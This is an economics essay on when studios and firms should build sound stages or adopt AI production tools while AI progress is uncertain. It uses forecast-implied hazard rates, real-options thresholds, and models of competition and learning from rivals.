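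Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film?* (2023) collects forecasts of a date that is relevant to studios. In March 2025 the median forecast was July 2030, 5.3 years away. By November 2025 it was January 2031, 5.2 years away, according to a listing beside Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024). The date had moved back six months, but the implied hazard was still 13% a year because the time remaining had barely changed.

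The same thing happened on the prediction market Manifold. In May 2025, traders in its market *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full* put the chance of a studio-quality film from a single prompt at 38%. By April 2026 the price had fallen to 26%. Both prices imply a hazard of about 18% a year, because the probability fell in line with the time left.

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) imply much lower rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave 2050, and the median superforecaster (a person with a strong forecasting record) 2047. The experts' date assumes that AGI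 arrives before 2100, which they gave an 80% probability. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, and the hazard over those 24 years is about 2.1% a year. Dividing 0.693 by 24 would give 2.9%, which is too high because it treats the chance by 2050 as 50%.

The table applies these hazards to a stage that would keep a quarter of its income after substitution, assuming 20% volatility. The last row uses another question about streaming charts, Metaculus' *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1* (2022), whose median forecast in October 2025 was June 2029.

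| Event | Forecast made | Hazard per year | Return needed under the NPV rule | Return needed to build now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April–May 2026 | 2.1% | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Acclaimed film made wholly by AI | November 2025 | 13% | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Studio-quality film from a prompt | April 2026 | 18% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| AI-generated film ranks first on a streaming service | October 2025 | 19% | 16.9% | 22.2% |

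In the first row, a stage that earns 12% passes the NPV test but falls short of the return needed to build now, so its owner waits. In the other rows it also fails the NPV test, and most boards would drop it. The stage starts to fail the NPV test at a hazard of about 6%. The owner of the same empty lot may therefore be waiting or may have given up, depending on which forecast they believe.

None of the four events is the same as stages losing work to AI. An AI film could top a streaming chart for a week while every stage stayed busy, and stages could empty long before anyone makes a whole film from one prompt. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, judged in mid-2026 that a studio-quality film from a single prompt was highly improbable by early 2028, partly because commercial incentives favour tools that film-makers control. It also listed feature-length AI films that people had already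 assembled from thousands of generated clips, such as the 95-minute *Hell Grind*. Film-makers who work this way don't need a stage. An analyst would therefore do better to ask forecasters about the stage's own income, for example when bookings in Georgia will fall to half their 2025 level, and to treat the published figures as a rough range.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Forecasts also show whether a constant hazard is a reasonable assumption. Under a constant hazard, the event has a 25% chance of happening within 0.42 times the median wait and a 75% chance of happening within twice the median wait. For the streaming question on Metaculus, the lower and upper quartiles were January 2027 and July 2038. The implied hazard falls from about 23% a year before January 2027 to 17% between then and the median, and to 8% between the median and July 2038.

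Disagreement among forecasters produces a falling hazard. If some expect AI films very soon and others expect them decades from now, most of the first group's probability falls in the early years, and if the event hasn't happened by then, the second group was probably right. In the AGI survey, by contrast, the hazard rises. Including the 20% chance of no AGI this century, it is about 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% or 2.7% a year from then until 2065.

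Suppose an analyst thinks a stage's annual hazard of substitution is equally likely to be 2%, the slow rate, or 20%, a fast one. Assume the stage's income is steady until substitution reduces it to zero. With an 8% discount rate, each dollar of yearly income is worth 1/0.10 = $10 at the slow rate and 1/0.28 = $3.57 at the fast one. The average is $6.79, so the NPV rule requires a return of 1/6.79 = 14.7%. An analyst who first averaged the hazards to 11% would require 19% and reject some projects with a positive NPV.

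The 19% is still useful because it is the return at which the company should stop waiting. During a short delay, the company loses income at the rate $x$. It saves interest at 8% of the cost a year, and it avoids the cost altogether if substitution happens during the delay, which has an average rate of 11% a year. Building now is better only if $x$ is at least 8% + 11% = 19% of the cost.

At a return between 14.7% and 19%, then, the stage is worth building, but worth more if delayed, even though its income doesn't fluctuate. Each quiet year now makes the slow rate more likely, whereas it gave no information when the hazard was known. After five quiet years, the probability of the slow rate has risen from 50% to 71%, the average hazard is 7.2%, and the return needed to build is 15.2%. An investor whose stage would earn 16% should wait a little under four years before building.

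The calculation should therefore represent disagreement among forecasters as a weighted spread of hazards. Averaging their median dates would discard the uncertainty that makes waiting worthwhile. The weights should also change as news arrives. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier in 2023–24, later in 2025 and earlier again between January and April 2026. The AI Futures Model forecasts when AI will automate coding, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported in August that its developers' dates had become slightly earlier.

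Economists have begun to include this sort of learning in models of AI. The research group Epoch AI includes it as an option in *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and economic growth, where investors revise their beliefs about how much computing power it takes to automate work. The simulation models investment in AI itself, which Epoch AI expects uncertainty to depress. By contrast, Liu's *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence and Humans in Management under Uncertainty* gives AI two possible quality levels with fixed odds, which firms never revise. Greater market volatility delays every strategy in Liu's model, but better odds for AI don't change the threshold for the human-only strategy, because human work earns the same whether or not AI performs well. A stage owner can't use that result, because the owner worries that good AI will cut the stage's income.

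Unknown parameters may matter in practice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) cites Gandhi and colleagues (2026), who use such parameters to explain why firms with high AI exposure cut investment after late 2022. Tewari's own model covers firms buying AI systems, whose value rises with AI progress, whereas the value of a stage falls.

### Assets that take years to build

All the thresholds so far assume that the stage opens as soon as the company pays for it. In practice, a stage takes about two years to build, so a company that pays at the start must discount the income for two more years. In the fluctuation model at 20% volatility, this raises the required return from 13.1% to 15.4%. Under a 10% hazard of total loss, the required return rises from 25.1% to 36%, because the stage may also become obsolete before it opens.

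Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange argued in *Investment Lags* (1996) that a building lag can also weaken the case for delay. A company that waits for good news before starting a long project will miss the best of the market, while one that started earlier will be ready to sell. If the early starter can also abandon the project part-way, bad news costs it only what it has spent so far. Greater uncertainty then raises a company's potential gain from starting early more than its potential loss, and may lead it to invest sooner.

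An error affects the numerical results in that article, but the argument doesn't depend on them. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) changes the model so that it can be solved exactly. Uncertainty reduces investment as usual when the lag is short, but when the lag is long enough, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls. A longer lag widens the range of uncertainty over which investment rises.

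*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) compares construction lags of one and eight years, using figures typical of electric utilities. More uncertainty postponed investment when the lag was one year but made little difference when it was eight. For plausible values, more uncertainty with the eight-year lag brought investment slightly forward and made the plants smaller. Two years is much nearer to one than to eight. In the model, a utility also pays a penalty when it can't meet demand, which gives it a reason to build early that a stage owner lacks.

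The ability to abandon the work is easier to check for a particular project. *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay* treats it as a further option during construction, with its own value. Suppose the company pays the stage's cost of 100 in two halves, one now and one in a year, just after it learns about substitution, and the stage opens a year after the second payment. Building now is worth −6.3 if the company must finish what it starts, and −0.6 if it can walk away after the first payment. Waiting to learn about substitution before starting is worth 17.9, which is still much more than building now with the option to abandon. The company should start now only if the first year's work costs less than about 4 of the 100, which might cover design and permits.

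Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that longer lags and greater uncertainty stop raising the threshold when a project is reversible enough or its value grows fast enough. Most of a stage's cost is sunk, and an owner who fears AI is unlikely to expect rents to grow rapidly, so the building lag is mostly another reason to wait. The argument for starting early is stronger for a data center on the same land, because demand is growing and the power connection keeps much of its value.

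## Deciding when to buy AI tools that keep improving

A company that puts off building a sound stage because of AI could spend the money on AI instead. It might set up a production system around a commercial video model, connecting the model to its editing tools, retraining its artists and redesigning how it approves shots. Most of that cost would be sunk, and a better model might appear before the work was finished.

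Suppose such a system costs 10 to install and saves 6 a year for three years, after which the company has no use for it. Ignoring interest, installing it now gains 8. Next year's version will cost the same and save 10 a year for the two remaining years, so waiting for it gains 10. Installing today's version and replacing it next year gains only 6. The company should wait, although today's version would pay for itself in under two years. It should buy now only if next year's version will save less than 9 a year.

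In *On technological expectations* (1976, reprinted 1983), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called expectations about future innovation a significant and neglected influence on when firms adopt new technology. Economists had found that other seemingly irrational behaviour made sense once they accounted for the changes people expected, and Rosenberg thought the same was true of firms that were slow to buy new machines.

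### Waiting for the next version

Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, turned the argument into a model. The firm knows what today's best technology is worth and expects several better versions, but doesn't know when they will arrive. It revises its estimate of when the next one will come according to how long ago the last one appeared. The firm buys the best version available once its own equipment has fallen far enough behind. If no new version appears for a while, the firm may buy one it earlier turned down, because it no longer expects a replacement so soon. Conversely, Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, points out that the announcement of a new discovery can delay purchases of the current technology in this model.

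Grenadier and Weiss (1997), in *Investment in technological innovations*, modeled a series of innovations as a series of options. The arrival date and profitability of each innovation are random, and a firm that adopts one learns to make better use of the next. Roche (2007), in *Technology Adoption under Uncertain Innovation Progress*, lists the model's four strategies. A firm may buy every version, skip one and buy a later one, buy early and keep what it has, or wait for a new version to appear and then buy the old one at a discount. The learning effect gives firms a reason to buy early that Rosenberg's argument lacks.

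Farzin, Huisman and Kort (1998), in *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption*, studied a competitive firm that can't reverse its choice of technology and knows neither when the next improvement will come nor how large it will be. If the firm can switch only once, it should wait longer than the NPV rule implies. They concluded that if it can switch several times, the NPV rule is correct for every switch except the last. If so, a studio that expects to replace its AI system every few years could, until its final purchase, ignore the option value of waiting.

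That conclusion was wrong. Ulrich Doraszelski found an error in the analysis in 2001, according to *Investment in Technological Innovations under Rivalry and Uncertainty* (Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos, 2015). A firm that accounts for the option value waits longer than the NPV rule implies, and Hoppe reports that this holds for any finite number of switches. This makes sense because a firm that switches today has one fewer switch left for later technologies.

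In Roche's own model, buying a new version on the day it sets a record is never optimal. Research follows a random path, so a new record suggests that another may follow soon. The firm does better to wait until progress has fallen some way below the record, then buy the version that set it. Firms upgrade later when progress is faster on average or more volatile.

The evidence is more limited than the theory. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, studied makers of printed circuit boards who were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new way of attaching components. Uncertainty about further progress discouraged them from adopting the current version, as Rosenberg would have predicted. Firms with more skill and knowledge were less likely to adopt early, so late buyers aren't necessarily badly informed.

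Steelmakers waited much longer. The basic oxygen furnace dates from 1949, but the first major US producer adopted it only in 1964, and 80% of US capacity used it by 1980, according to Hoppe. Doraszelski argues that firms may have been waiting for the furnace to improve enough. The dates fit his explanation, but they would also fit if firms had simply kept their old furnaces until they wore out.

### The Osborne effect

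The best-known story about buyers holding off concerns Osborne Computer, which sold the first commercially successful portable computer, the Osborne 1. In early 1983 its founder, Adam Osborne, began showing journalists a successor, the Executive. Ahl (1984), in *Osborne Computer Corporation*, wrote that dealers heard about it and cancelled their Osborne 1 orders in large numbers. The company cut the price from its original $1,795 to $995 by August and filed for bankruptcy on 13 September (prices and dates from Press, *The Osborne Effect*). People have since used "Osborne effect" for any case where buyers stop buying a product because its maker has announced a better one.

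Most people who have studied the story closely don't believe that the announcement sank the company. Journalist Harry McCracken's 2011 history for Technologizer cites a June 1983 report that linked falling sales to delays with the Executive and with a part that would have made it compatible with the IBM PC. By his account, which Press quotes, the Osborne 1 already looked outdated by 1983, and buyers who had lost interest in it could buy a Kaypro or a Compaq right away. The Kaypro had a larger screen than the Executive and cost $400 less.

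The Register's *No Osborne Effect at Osborne* (2005) adds a mistake described in Osborne's memoir. Sales had slowed for some months, but the new Executive model was shipping and money was coming in again. A company executive then found $150,000 of leftover circuit boards for the old model and spent $2 million turning them into computers, partly because the supplier had destroyed the moulds for the case. John Dvorak, who wrote the memoir with Osborne, confirmed the account.

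The sceptics accept that some buyers held off, but dispute that this caused Osborne's bankruptcy. Dvorak thought the legend came from North Star, which sold controllers for floppy disk drives. Around 1978 it announced a controller with double the capacity at the same price, before it had any to ship. Sales of the old one stopped, and North Star nearly went broke. This is a clearer example of waiting than Osborne's, because North Star's customers were waiting for a specific product at a known price, while many of Osborne's went to a competitor. AI vendors can lose customers to competitors too, so a fall in one vendor's sales doesn't show that its customers are waiting.

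### Deploying, piloting or waiting

Buyers of computers in 1983 could buy or wait. A firm considering AI can also run a pilot, a small trial in which it learns to use the technology without committing to a full system. Tewari compares the three choices in a two-date model.

Let $m_0$ be the quality of the best AI available today, and $M$ its quality at the second date, which is uncertain and has mean $\mu$. Tewari calls this quality the frontier. The firm's own skill at using AI is $k_0$, and $A$ is a scale factor, so using AI of quality $m$ earns $Ak_0m$ per period. Full deployment has a sunk cost $I$, and $\delta$ discounts the second period. The payoff from deploying now is

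$$D = Ak_0m_0 - I + \delta A(k_0+d)\,[\,m_0 + \rho(\mu - m_0)\,]$$

Here $d$ is the skill the firm gains by running the system, and $\rho$ is the share of future progress that the installed system captures. $\rho$ is near 0 for a firm that builds its workflow tightly around one vendor's model and near 1 for a firm that can swap in each new model at little cost.

The payoffs from waiting and from piloting are

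$$W = \delta\,E[\max(Ak_0M - I,\,0)], \qquad P = -p + \delta\,E[\max(A(k_0+\ell)M - I,\,0)]$$

where $p$ is the cost of the pilot and $\ell$ the skill it builds. In both cases the firm sees the new frontier before it decides whether to pay $I$, so it can walk away from a bad outcome. Greater uncertainty about $M$ therefore raises $W$ and $P$. It leaves $D$ unchanged, because $D$ depends only on the average.

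In Tewari's example, $A = 1$, $k_0 = 0.8$, $m_0 = 1$, $I = 2$, $\delta = 0.95$, $d = 0.2$, $\ell = 0.4$ and $p = 0.12$. If the expected frontier is 1.8 and $\rho$ is 0.2, deploying is worth 0.8 − 2 + 0.95 × 1.16 = −0.098. Waiting is worth 0.014 and the pilot is worth 0.117.

The pilot is worth more than waiting because it lowers the frontier the firm needs to deploy later. Under Tewari's assumptions, a firm that only waited would deploy at the second date if the frontier reached 2.5, which has about a 5% chance. After a pilot, the firm would deploy if the frontier reached 1.67, which has about a 57% chance.

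| Expected frontier | ρ | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.206 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.548 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Tewari reports the rows for 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the rows for 0.6 follow from the same formulas. They show how faster expected progress can delay full deployment. A firm with a $\rho$ of 0.6 should deploy now if it expects a frontier of 1.8, but run a pilot first if it expects 2.4. Deploying has become more valuable, but the pilot has gained more, because a system installed today captures only 60% of the extra progress, while a firm that pilots and then deploys gets all of it. In general, a small improvement in every possible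 future frontier helps piloting more than deploying when

$$(k_0+\ell)\times\Pr(\text{deploying after the pilot}) > \rho\,(k_0+d)$$

If the expected frontier is 1.8, deploying now beats the pilot when $\rho$ is at least 0.48. If the expected frontier is 2.4, $\rho$ must be at least 0.73.

In Liu's model, by contrast, firms adopt AI sooner when it is more likely to perform well. The two results are compatible because the odds in Liu's model stay fixed over time, so better odds are only a reason to buy. Tewari's firms are comparing today's AI with a better one they could have later.

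Tewari works for Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and enterprise software, and he discloses that he may hold investments that the subject could affect. A finding that firms should start pilots early rather than wait suits companies that sell AI. The algebra is easy to check, but the numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real firms. Tewari also assumes that the firm can afford any of the three choices and that making a system easy to upgrade costs nothing.

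### Reasons to buy now

**Low sunk cost.** A firm that rents an AI tool by the month and dislikes it loses little more than a month's fee. It also gets new versions as the vendor releases them, so its $\rho$ should be high. In Tewari's case with an expected frontier of 1.8, halving the sunk cost to 1 and setting $\rho$ to 1 makes deploying worth 1.51, the pilot 0.98 and waiting 0.42. Renting still leaves some sunk cost, because the firm has to connect the tool to its other systems, set up controls and change how people work. These costs are much higher for a studio that rebuilds its visual effects pipeline around a video generator than for an artist who uses one through a web page and avoids almost all of them.

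Tewari acknowledges that full deployment may teach a firm more than a pilot, because the firm has to cope with real production. His numbers, however, assume that the pilot builds twice as much skill as deployment. If deployment taught as much as the pilot, deploying would be worth 0.122 at an expected frontier of 1.8 and a $\rho$ of 0.2, slightly more than the pilot's 0.117. At an expected frontier of 2.4, the pilot would still be worth much more, at 0.726 compared with 0.259. The advice to pilot first therefore holds up better for firms that expect rapid progress than for those that expect moderate progress.

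Tewari's model leaves out competition, but Tewari suggests subtracting a fixed cost of delay from the values of waiting and piloting. When $\rho$ is 0.6 and the expected frontier is 2.4, a cost of 0.18 is enough to make immediate deployment the best choice. In Chronopoulos and Tsekrekos's model, a firm without competitors may benefit from skipping a version, but a firm with one rival always does better by buying each version as it comes out.

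Moving first isn't always an advantage. Hoppe cites research by Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis on 50 markets, in which later entrants did better on average and almost half of the pioneers failed. But that research is about firms launching products, and a studio that adopts an AI tool late may have higher costs than its competitors until it does.

### When both kinds of spending stop

A company worried about AI may hold back from investing in both stages and AI systems, instead of moving its money from one to the other. Suppose the company considering the stage in the earlier example can also buy an AI production system. The system costs 40, all of it sunk, and earns 5 in its first year.

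The stage's prospects are the same as before. If AI stalls, the system goes on earning 5 a year. If AI advances and substitution follows, which has a 40% chance, the system's income falls to 1 because customers prefer the output of better systems. One of those better systems will also cost 40 and will earn 8 a year, so the company will buy it whatever it already owns. At a discount rate of 8%:

| | Stage | AI system |
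|---|---|---|
| Value of buying now | 8.3 | 21.6 |
| Value of waiting a year | 27.8 | 34.7 |
| Spending this year | 0 | 0 |
| Spending next year if AI stalls | 100 | 40 |
| Spending next year if AI advances | 0 | 40 |

Both projects have a positive NPV, and the company has the money for both, but it should buy neither this year. If AI advances, the company would regret both building the stage and installing today's system, so buying the system wouldn't hedge its investment in the stage. Better AI would benefit its AI business as a whole, but under the bad news principle that gain doesn't count in favour of buying now.

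The result depends on the cost of installation. If the company could install either version for 10 instead of 40, it should start using AI at once, and only its spending on the stage would stop. A company that rents its tools is more likely to have such low installation costs than one that builds its own system.

The case for delay is stronger if the company can film the same scenes with either the AI system or the stage, and so needs only one. Waiting is then worth 50.0, compared with 21.6 for installing the AI system now and 16.7 for building the stage now, even though the last two figures allow for a later change of method. Kaboski (2005), in *Factor price uncertainty, technology choice and investment delay*, found a similar effect in a model where a firm chooses once between technologies that use inputs in different proportions. Uncertainty about input prices can make the firm delay a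 profitable investment because it doesn't yet know which technology will be cheaper.

Comparing spending on stages with spending on AI tools helps to separate waiting from other reasons for cutting investment. A company that has given up on stages has no reason to hold back on AI tools, so its AI spending should hold steady or rise. A company that lacks money would probably cut both, as would one that is waiting on both. Pilots may distinguish these last two cases, because Tewari expects greater uncertainty about the frontier to reduce full deployments but possibly increase pilots, while a company short of cash would have trouble paying for either.

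## When many firms' delays become an industry freeze

If one company postpones building a sound stage while its competitors go ahead with theirs, the industry's investment hardly changes. Whether many delays add up to a freeze depends on how competitors respond to the same threat and what they can learn from one another.

### Why competition does not remove the delay

The thresholds calculated so far are for a company with no competitors. Waiting can still make sense when rivals might take the business. Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that in an industry of many small firms, each may do best to invest at the same threshold as a firm that ignores its rivals.

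A firm that ignores rivals makes two mistakes that cancel out. It overestimates what a stage will earn, because it forgets that high rents attract new stages. It also overestimates the value of waiting, because it expects to collect those high rents later.

The fluctuation model shows the cancellation exactly. Let $x$ be a stage's yearly income, $I$ its cost, $\rho$ the discount rate and $\beta$ the same root as before, with no drift. Suppose rivals build whenever income reaches a level $x^*$. Income can then never rise above $x^*$, and this cap makes the stage worth less than $x/\rho$:

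$$V(x) = \frac{x}{\rho} - Bx^{\beta}$$

where $Bx^{\beta}$ is the value lost to future competitors. At the cap, new building absorbs any further rise in demand, so the stage's value stops rising and $V'(x^*) = 0$. Companies also keep entering until a new stage is worth only what it costs, so $V(x^*) = I$. Together these conditions give

$$x^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta-1}\,\rho I$$

which is the lone company's threshold. At an 8% discount rate and 20% volatility, it is 13.1 for a stage that costs 100. The lone company sees a stage worth 164 at that point and an option worth 64 that it must give up to build. A company that allows for rivals sees a stage worth 100 and an option worth nothing. An analyst can therefore either allow for new entrants or charge for the lost option, but doing both would count the same risk twice.

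The two-date example gives the same result. If AI stalls, companies will add stages until each earns 8 a year, so a stage built today will be worth 100 at the end of year 1 instead of 150. If substitution comes, it will still be worth 37.5. The NPV of building now is

$$\frac{12 + 0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 37.5}{1.08} - 100 = -19.4$$

The lone company had an NPV of 8.3 and lost 19.4 by not waiting. Here the 19.4 is a direct loss. To break even, the stage would have to earn 33 in its first year, the same amount the lone company needed when the answer was a year away.

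This makes waiting harder to recognise from outside. A company in a competitive industry can truthfully report that a new stage would be unprofitable, although it would build one as soon as AI stalled. Land and permit prices also become weaker evidence of waiting. Oil companies paid for offshore leases because leases were scarce. If any company can get a suitable lot, none will pay extra for the right to build later, even in a freeze.

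### Shared threats and private ones

*Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1996) uses a similar model to separate uncertainty that a whole industry shares from uncertainty about a single firm. After good news for the industry, new firms enter and hold prices down. After bad news, firms can't recover their sunk costs, so capacity doesn't shrink fast enough to hold prices up. Shared uncertainty therefore lowers each firm's profits in bad times more than it raises them in good times, so firms demand a higher return before they invest.

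Good luck at one firm doesn't attract such a rush of entrants. Suppose 4 in 10 new stages will earn only a quarter as much as the rest, because of a poor location or a lost tenant, and owners find out which kind they have only after building, so they learn nothing by waiting a year. Companies will build as long as stages earn 8 on average, which means 11.4 for the successful ones and 2.9 for the others. In the AI example, where the odds are the same, companies wait for 33.

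Caballero and Pindyck measured uncertainty in 20 broad US manufacturing industries and 443 narrower ones between 1958 and 1986. In the broad industries, a rise in volatility from 10% to 20% a year was associated with a required return about a fifth higher, such as 36% instead of 30%. For the stage, the fluctuation model gives a somewhat larger proportional rise over the same range of volatility, from 10.3 to 13.1. The estimated effect in the narrower industries was about half as large as in the broad ones, which fits the theory if more of their volatility is specific to individual firms.

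Caballero and Pindyck call these numbers suggestive and don't treat them as a test. They couldn't observe the threshold, so they used the years of highest profitability as a stand-in. But a more volatile series will have higher peaks whether or not firms are waiting.

AI substitution is mostly a shared threat, because a video model that leaves one soundstage empty will probably leave others empty too. The risk that a particular film will flop is largely specific to its studio, and it has never led studios to halt their slates together.

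### When a freeze is efficient

This kind of freeze can occur without anyone making a mistake. A planner who owned every stage and cared only about the stages' value to film-makers would also wait, because the planner's calculation is the same as the competitive company's. One more stage built today would provide 12 of benefit this year. Next year it would save the planner 100 if AI stalls, because the planner would otherwise build a stage then, and it would be worth 37.5 if substitution comes. A subsidy large enough to get the stage built now would fund a stage that costs 100 and is worth 80.6.

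This argument assumes that rents reflect what stages are worth, that firms learn nothing from each other's projects, and that the pause does no lasting damage, such as set builders leaving the trade for good. If any of these assumptions fails, a firm's decision to wait may leave others worse off.

### Rivals who move first

When there are only a few owners, each has a reason to hold back from building, because a new stage lowers the rent on the stages it already has. But each also has a reason to build quickly, because a rival's new stage would lower that rent just as much.

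Steven Grenadier modeled this situation in 2002. If $n$ equal owners face demand for stages with elasticity $\eta$, meaning that a 1% fall in rent raises demand by $\eta$%, each owner counts only a fraction $1 - 1/(n\eta)$ of the rent on a new stage as a gain. The table applies this formula to the fluctuation example with an elasticity of 2.

| Number of owners | Yearly income needed to build, per 100 of cost | Value of the new stage, allowing for later building |
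|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.2 | 200 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 133 |
| 10 | 13.8 | 105 |
| Very many | 13.1 | 100 |

As Grenadier emphasised, competition among fairly few firms is enough to remove nearly all of the premium over cost. But the income needed to justify investing never falls to the 8 of the ordinary NPV rule. It stops at Leahy's threshold, where investing has an NPV of zero only if firms allow for later entrants.

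Back and Paulsen (2009), in *Open-Loop Equilibria and Perfect Competition in Option Exercise Games*, showed that Grenadier's rule only describes firms that fix their investment plans in advance and never respond to each other. If firms can respond, any owner can build slightly sooner and take the growth that the others were saving for later. Back and Paulsen identified an equilibrium for firms that do respond, in which the option to delay is worth nothing and every firm follows the NPV rule. Two owners would then build at 13.1 instead of 17.5.

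Novy-Marx (2007), in *An Equilibrium Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, found the opposite for firms that differ from one another. In his model, the premium for waiting remains large despite competition, and firms pass up some projects with a positive NPV. Studio lots differ in location and in what else their owners could do with the land. The owner of a rare lot near a large pool of crews can wait with less fear of being undercut than the owner of one warehouse among many.

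Sometimes there is room for only one project. Suppose a county will permit a single stage and several companies want the permit. If they all wait, each has an equal chance of getting it next year, when it will be worth 27.8 on average in today's money. A company that applies now gets a stage with an NPV of 8.3.

| Companies that want the permit | Each one's expected gain if all wait | Gain from applying now, alone |
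|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.9 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

Two or three companies can all wait, each content to take its chance. With four, at least one will apply now. Even with two, waiting can break down, because a company that expects its rival to apply should apply too, since an even chance of getting 8.3 is better than nothing. The race ends the freeze but loses the 19.4 that waiting would have been worth.

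Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, found the same two possibilities in a more general setting. With two firms, the fear of being beaten can push the first to adopt so early that it is no better off than the second. But if the gain from being first is small enough, both can adopt late and together. In the two-firm model of *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments*, volatile demand favours joint delay. When volatility is high, the only equilibrium is for both firms to invest together, at the date that is best for society.

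A race to build first is unlikely to end a freeze in stage construction, because uncertainty about AI is high and a new stage gives its owner little lasting advantage over a rival who opens one two years later. A race is more likely where one project can shut out the next, for example by taking a scarce power connection.

### Rents that rise as stages wear out

A freeze also weakens itself, because old stages fall out of use while nobody builds, and rents on the remaining ones can rise. If stages wear out at rate $\delta$ a year and demand is steady, rents rise at $\delta/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the elasticity of demand. With 5% wear and an elasticity of 2, that is 2.5% a year.

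How much this helps depends on how far rents are from the threshold. A stage that would earn 12 needs about 3.6 years to reach the 13.1 required under ordinary fluctuations, but 40 years to reach the 33 required when an answer is a year away. In the second case, the answer will end the freeze long before rents do. Both times would be somewhat longer if they included the effect of wear on the threshold itself. Empty stages slow the process further, because rents won't rise much until the surplus has gone. In Georgia, one owner estimated that three-quarters of stages stood empty, so a rise in rents there is a long way off.

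### Waiting to see what others do

So far, each firm has learned as time passes. A firm may also learn by watching others, which can make a freeze last longer than it should. Chamley and Gale (1994), in *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, studied firms whose profits don't depend on each other. Each firm has private information about whether investment will be profitable, and reveals it only by investing.

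Lecture notes on *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* include a simple version of the model with two possible market states, which the following numbers illustrate. A project costs 60 and returns 100 if the market is good and nothing if it is bad, and the two states are equally likely. Two companies have each studied the market, and each study has a 70% chance of being right. A company whose study is encouraging expects to gain 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10 by investing now.

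If a company with an encouraging study knew that the other company's study was also encouraging, it would put the chance of a good market at 84% and expect to gain 24.5 by investing. If the other study was discouraging, the two would cancel out, and it would expect to lose 10. There is a 58% chance that the other study is encouraging. If a rival with an encouraging study were certain to invest this year, waiting a year to see what it did would be worth 0.58 × 24.5 / 1.08 = 13.1, more than the 10 expected from investing now. But the rival has the same reason to wait, and if both wait, neither learns the result of the other's study.

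In equilibrium, each encouraged company has a 76% chance of investing at once, which makes waiting worth 10, the same as investing now. The companies are no better off than if they couldn't see each other's decisions, because the losses from delay cancel the gains from watching. Even if both are encouraged, there is a 6% chance that neither invests in the first year. Each then takes the other's inaction as bad news and gives up, although their two studies together would have justified investing.

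Chamley and Gale found that once there are many firms, adding more does not raise the rate of investment and only increases the number that wait. With a very large number of firms, a period of very low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. If firms can respond to each other almost immediately, the episode ends quickly, but investment may collapse as firms copy each other's caution. Longer reaction times remove that danger.

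Firms can also neglect their own research because they hope to use a rival's. In *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023), two firms choose how fast to investigate a project and when to invest in it. The outcome with the highest combined payoff requires them to behave differently, so an industry where every studio follows the same policy of careful observation is unlikely to reach it.

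Pablo Fajgelbaum, Edouard Schaal and Mathieu Taschereau-Dumouchel extended the idea to a whole economy in *Uncertainty Traps* (2017). When firms learn from each other's activity, low activity produces little information, so uncertainty stays high and keeps activity low. The economy recovers quickly from a small shock, but the effects of a large one can long outlast its cause.

An invented example shows how the size of a shock can determine whether an industry freezes. Suppose demand for a new kind of film shifts by about 10% a year, and each project under way gives the industry an estimate of demand with a typical error of 63%. The typical error in the industry's forecast for the next year settles at 16% with ten projects running and 26% with only one. Suppose also that companies start projects only when the forecast error is below 20%. A shock that raises the forecast error from 16% to 18%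 fades because the ten projects continue. A shock that raises it to 22% stops nine of them, and the error climbs towards 26% and stays there.

A similar loop can run through lenders. Straub and Ulbricht (2017) model credit crunches in which investors become more pessimistic, more uncertain and more divided, and these beliefs help to keep credit scarce. In their calibration, this mechanism accounts for a considerable part of the slow US recovery after 2008. Delay and lack of funding reinforce each other in such an episode, so neither fully explains it alone.

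### When the news comes from AI laboratories

In all of these learning models, an industry that stops investing also stops producing the information it needs. But much of the news about AI comes from outside the industries it affects. A laboratory will release its next video model whether or not anyone in Georgia starts building a stage. A freeze in stage building therefore doesn't slow the news about what AI can do, and there is no reason to expect a trap. Stage builders are closer to Bernanke's original case, in which information arrives on its own. The efficiency argument still holds for them, because a company that waits doesn't deprive others of evidence.

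A laboratory's release of a model can't show whether studios can use it on a real production at a reasonable cost, or whether audiences will pay to see the result. Studios find out by making and releasing films. If most of them hold back, they learn slowly, and every studio would like a rival to go first. The models of learning from others therefore fit the purchase of AI production systems much better than the building of stages. They also suggest that Tewari's pilots may help the industry less than they help the firms that run them, because rivals learn nothing from a pilot whose results stay inside the company.

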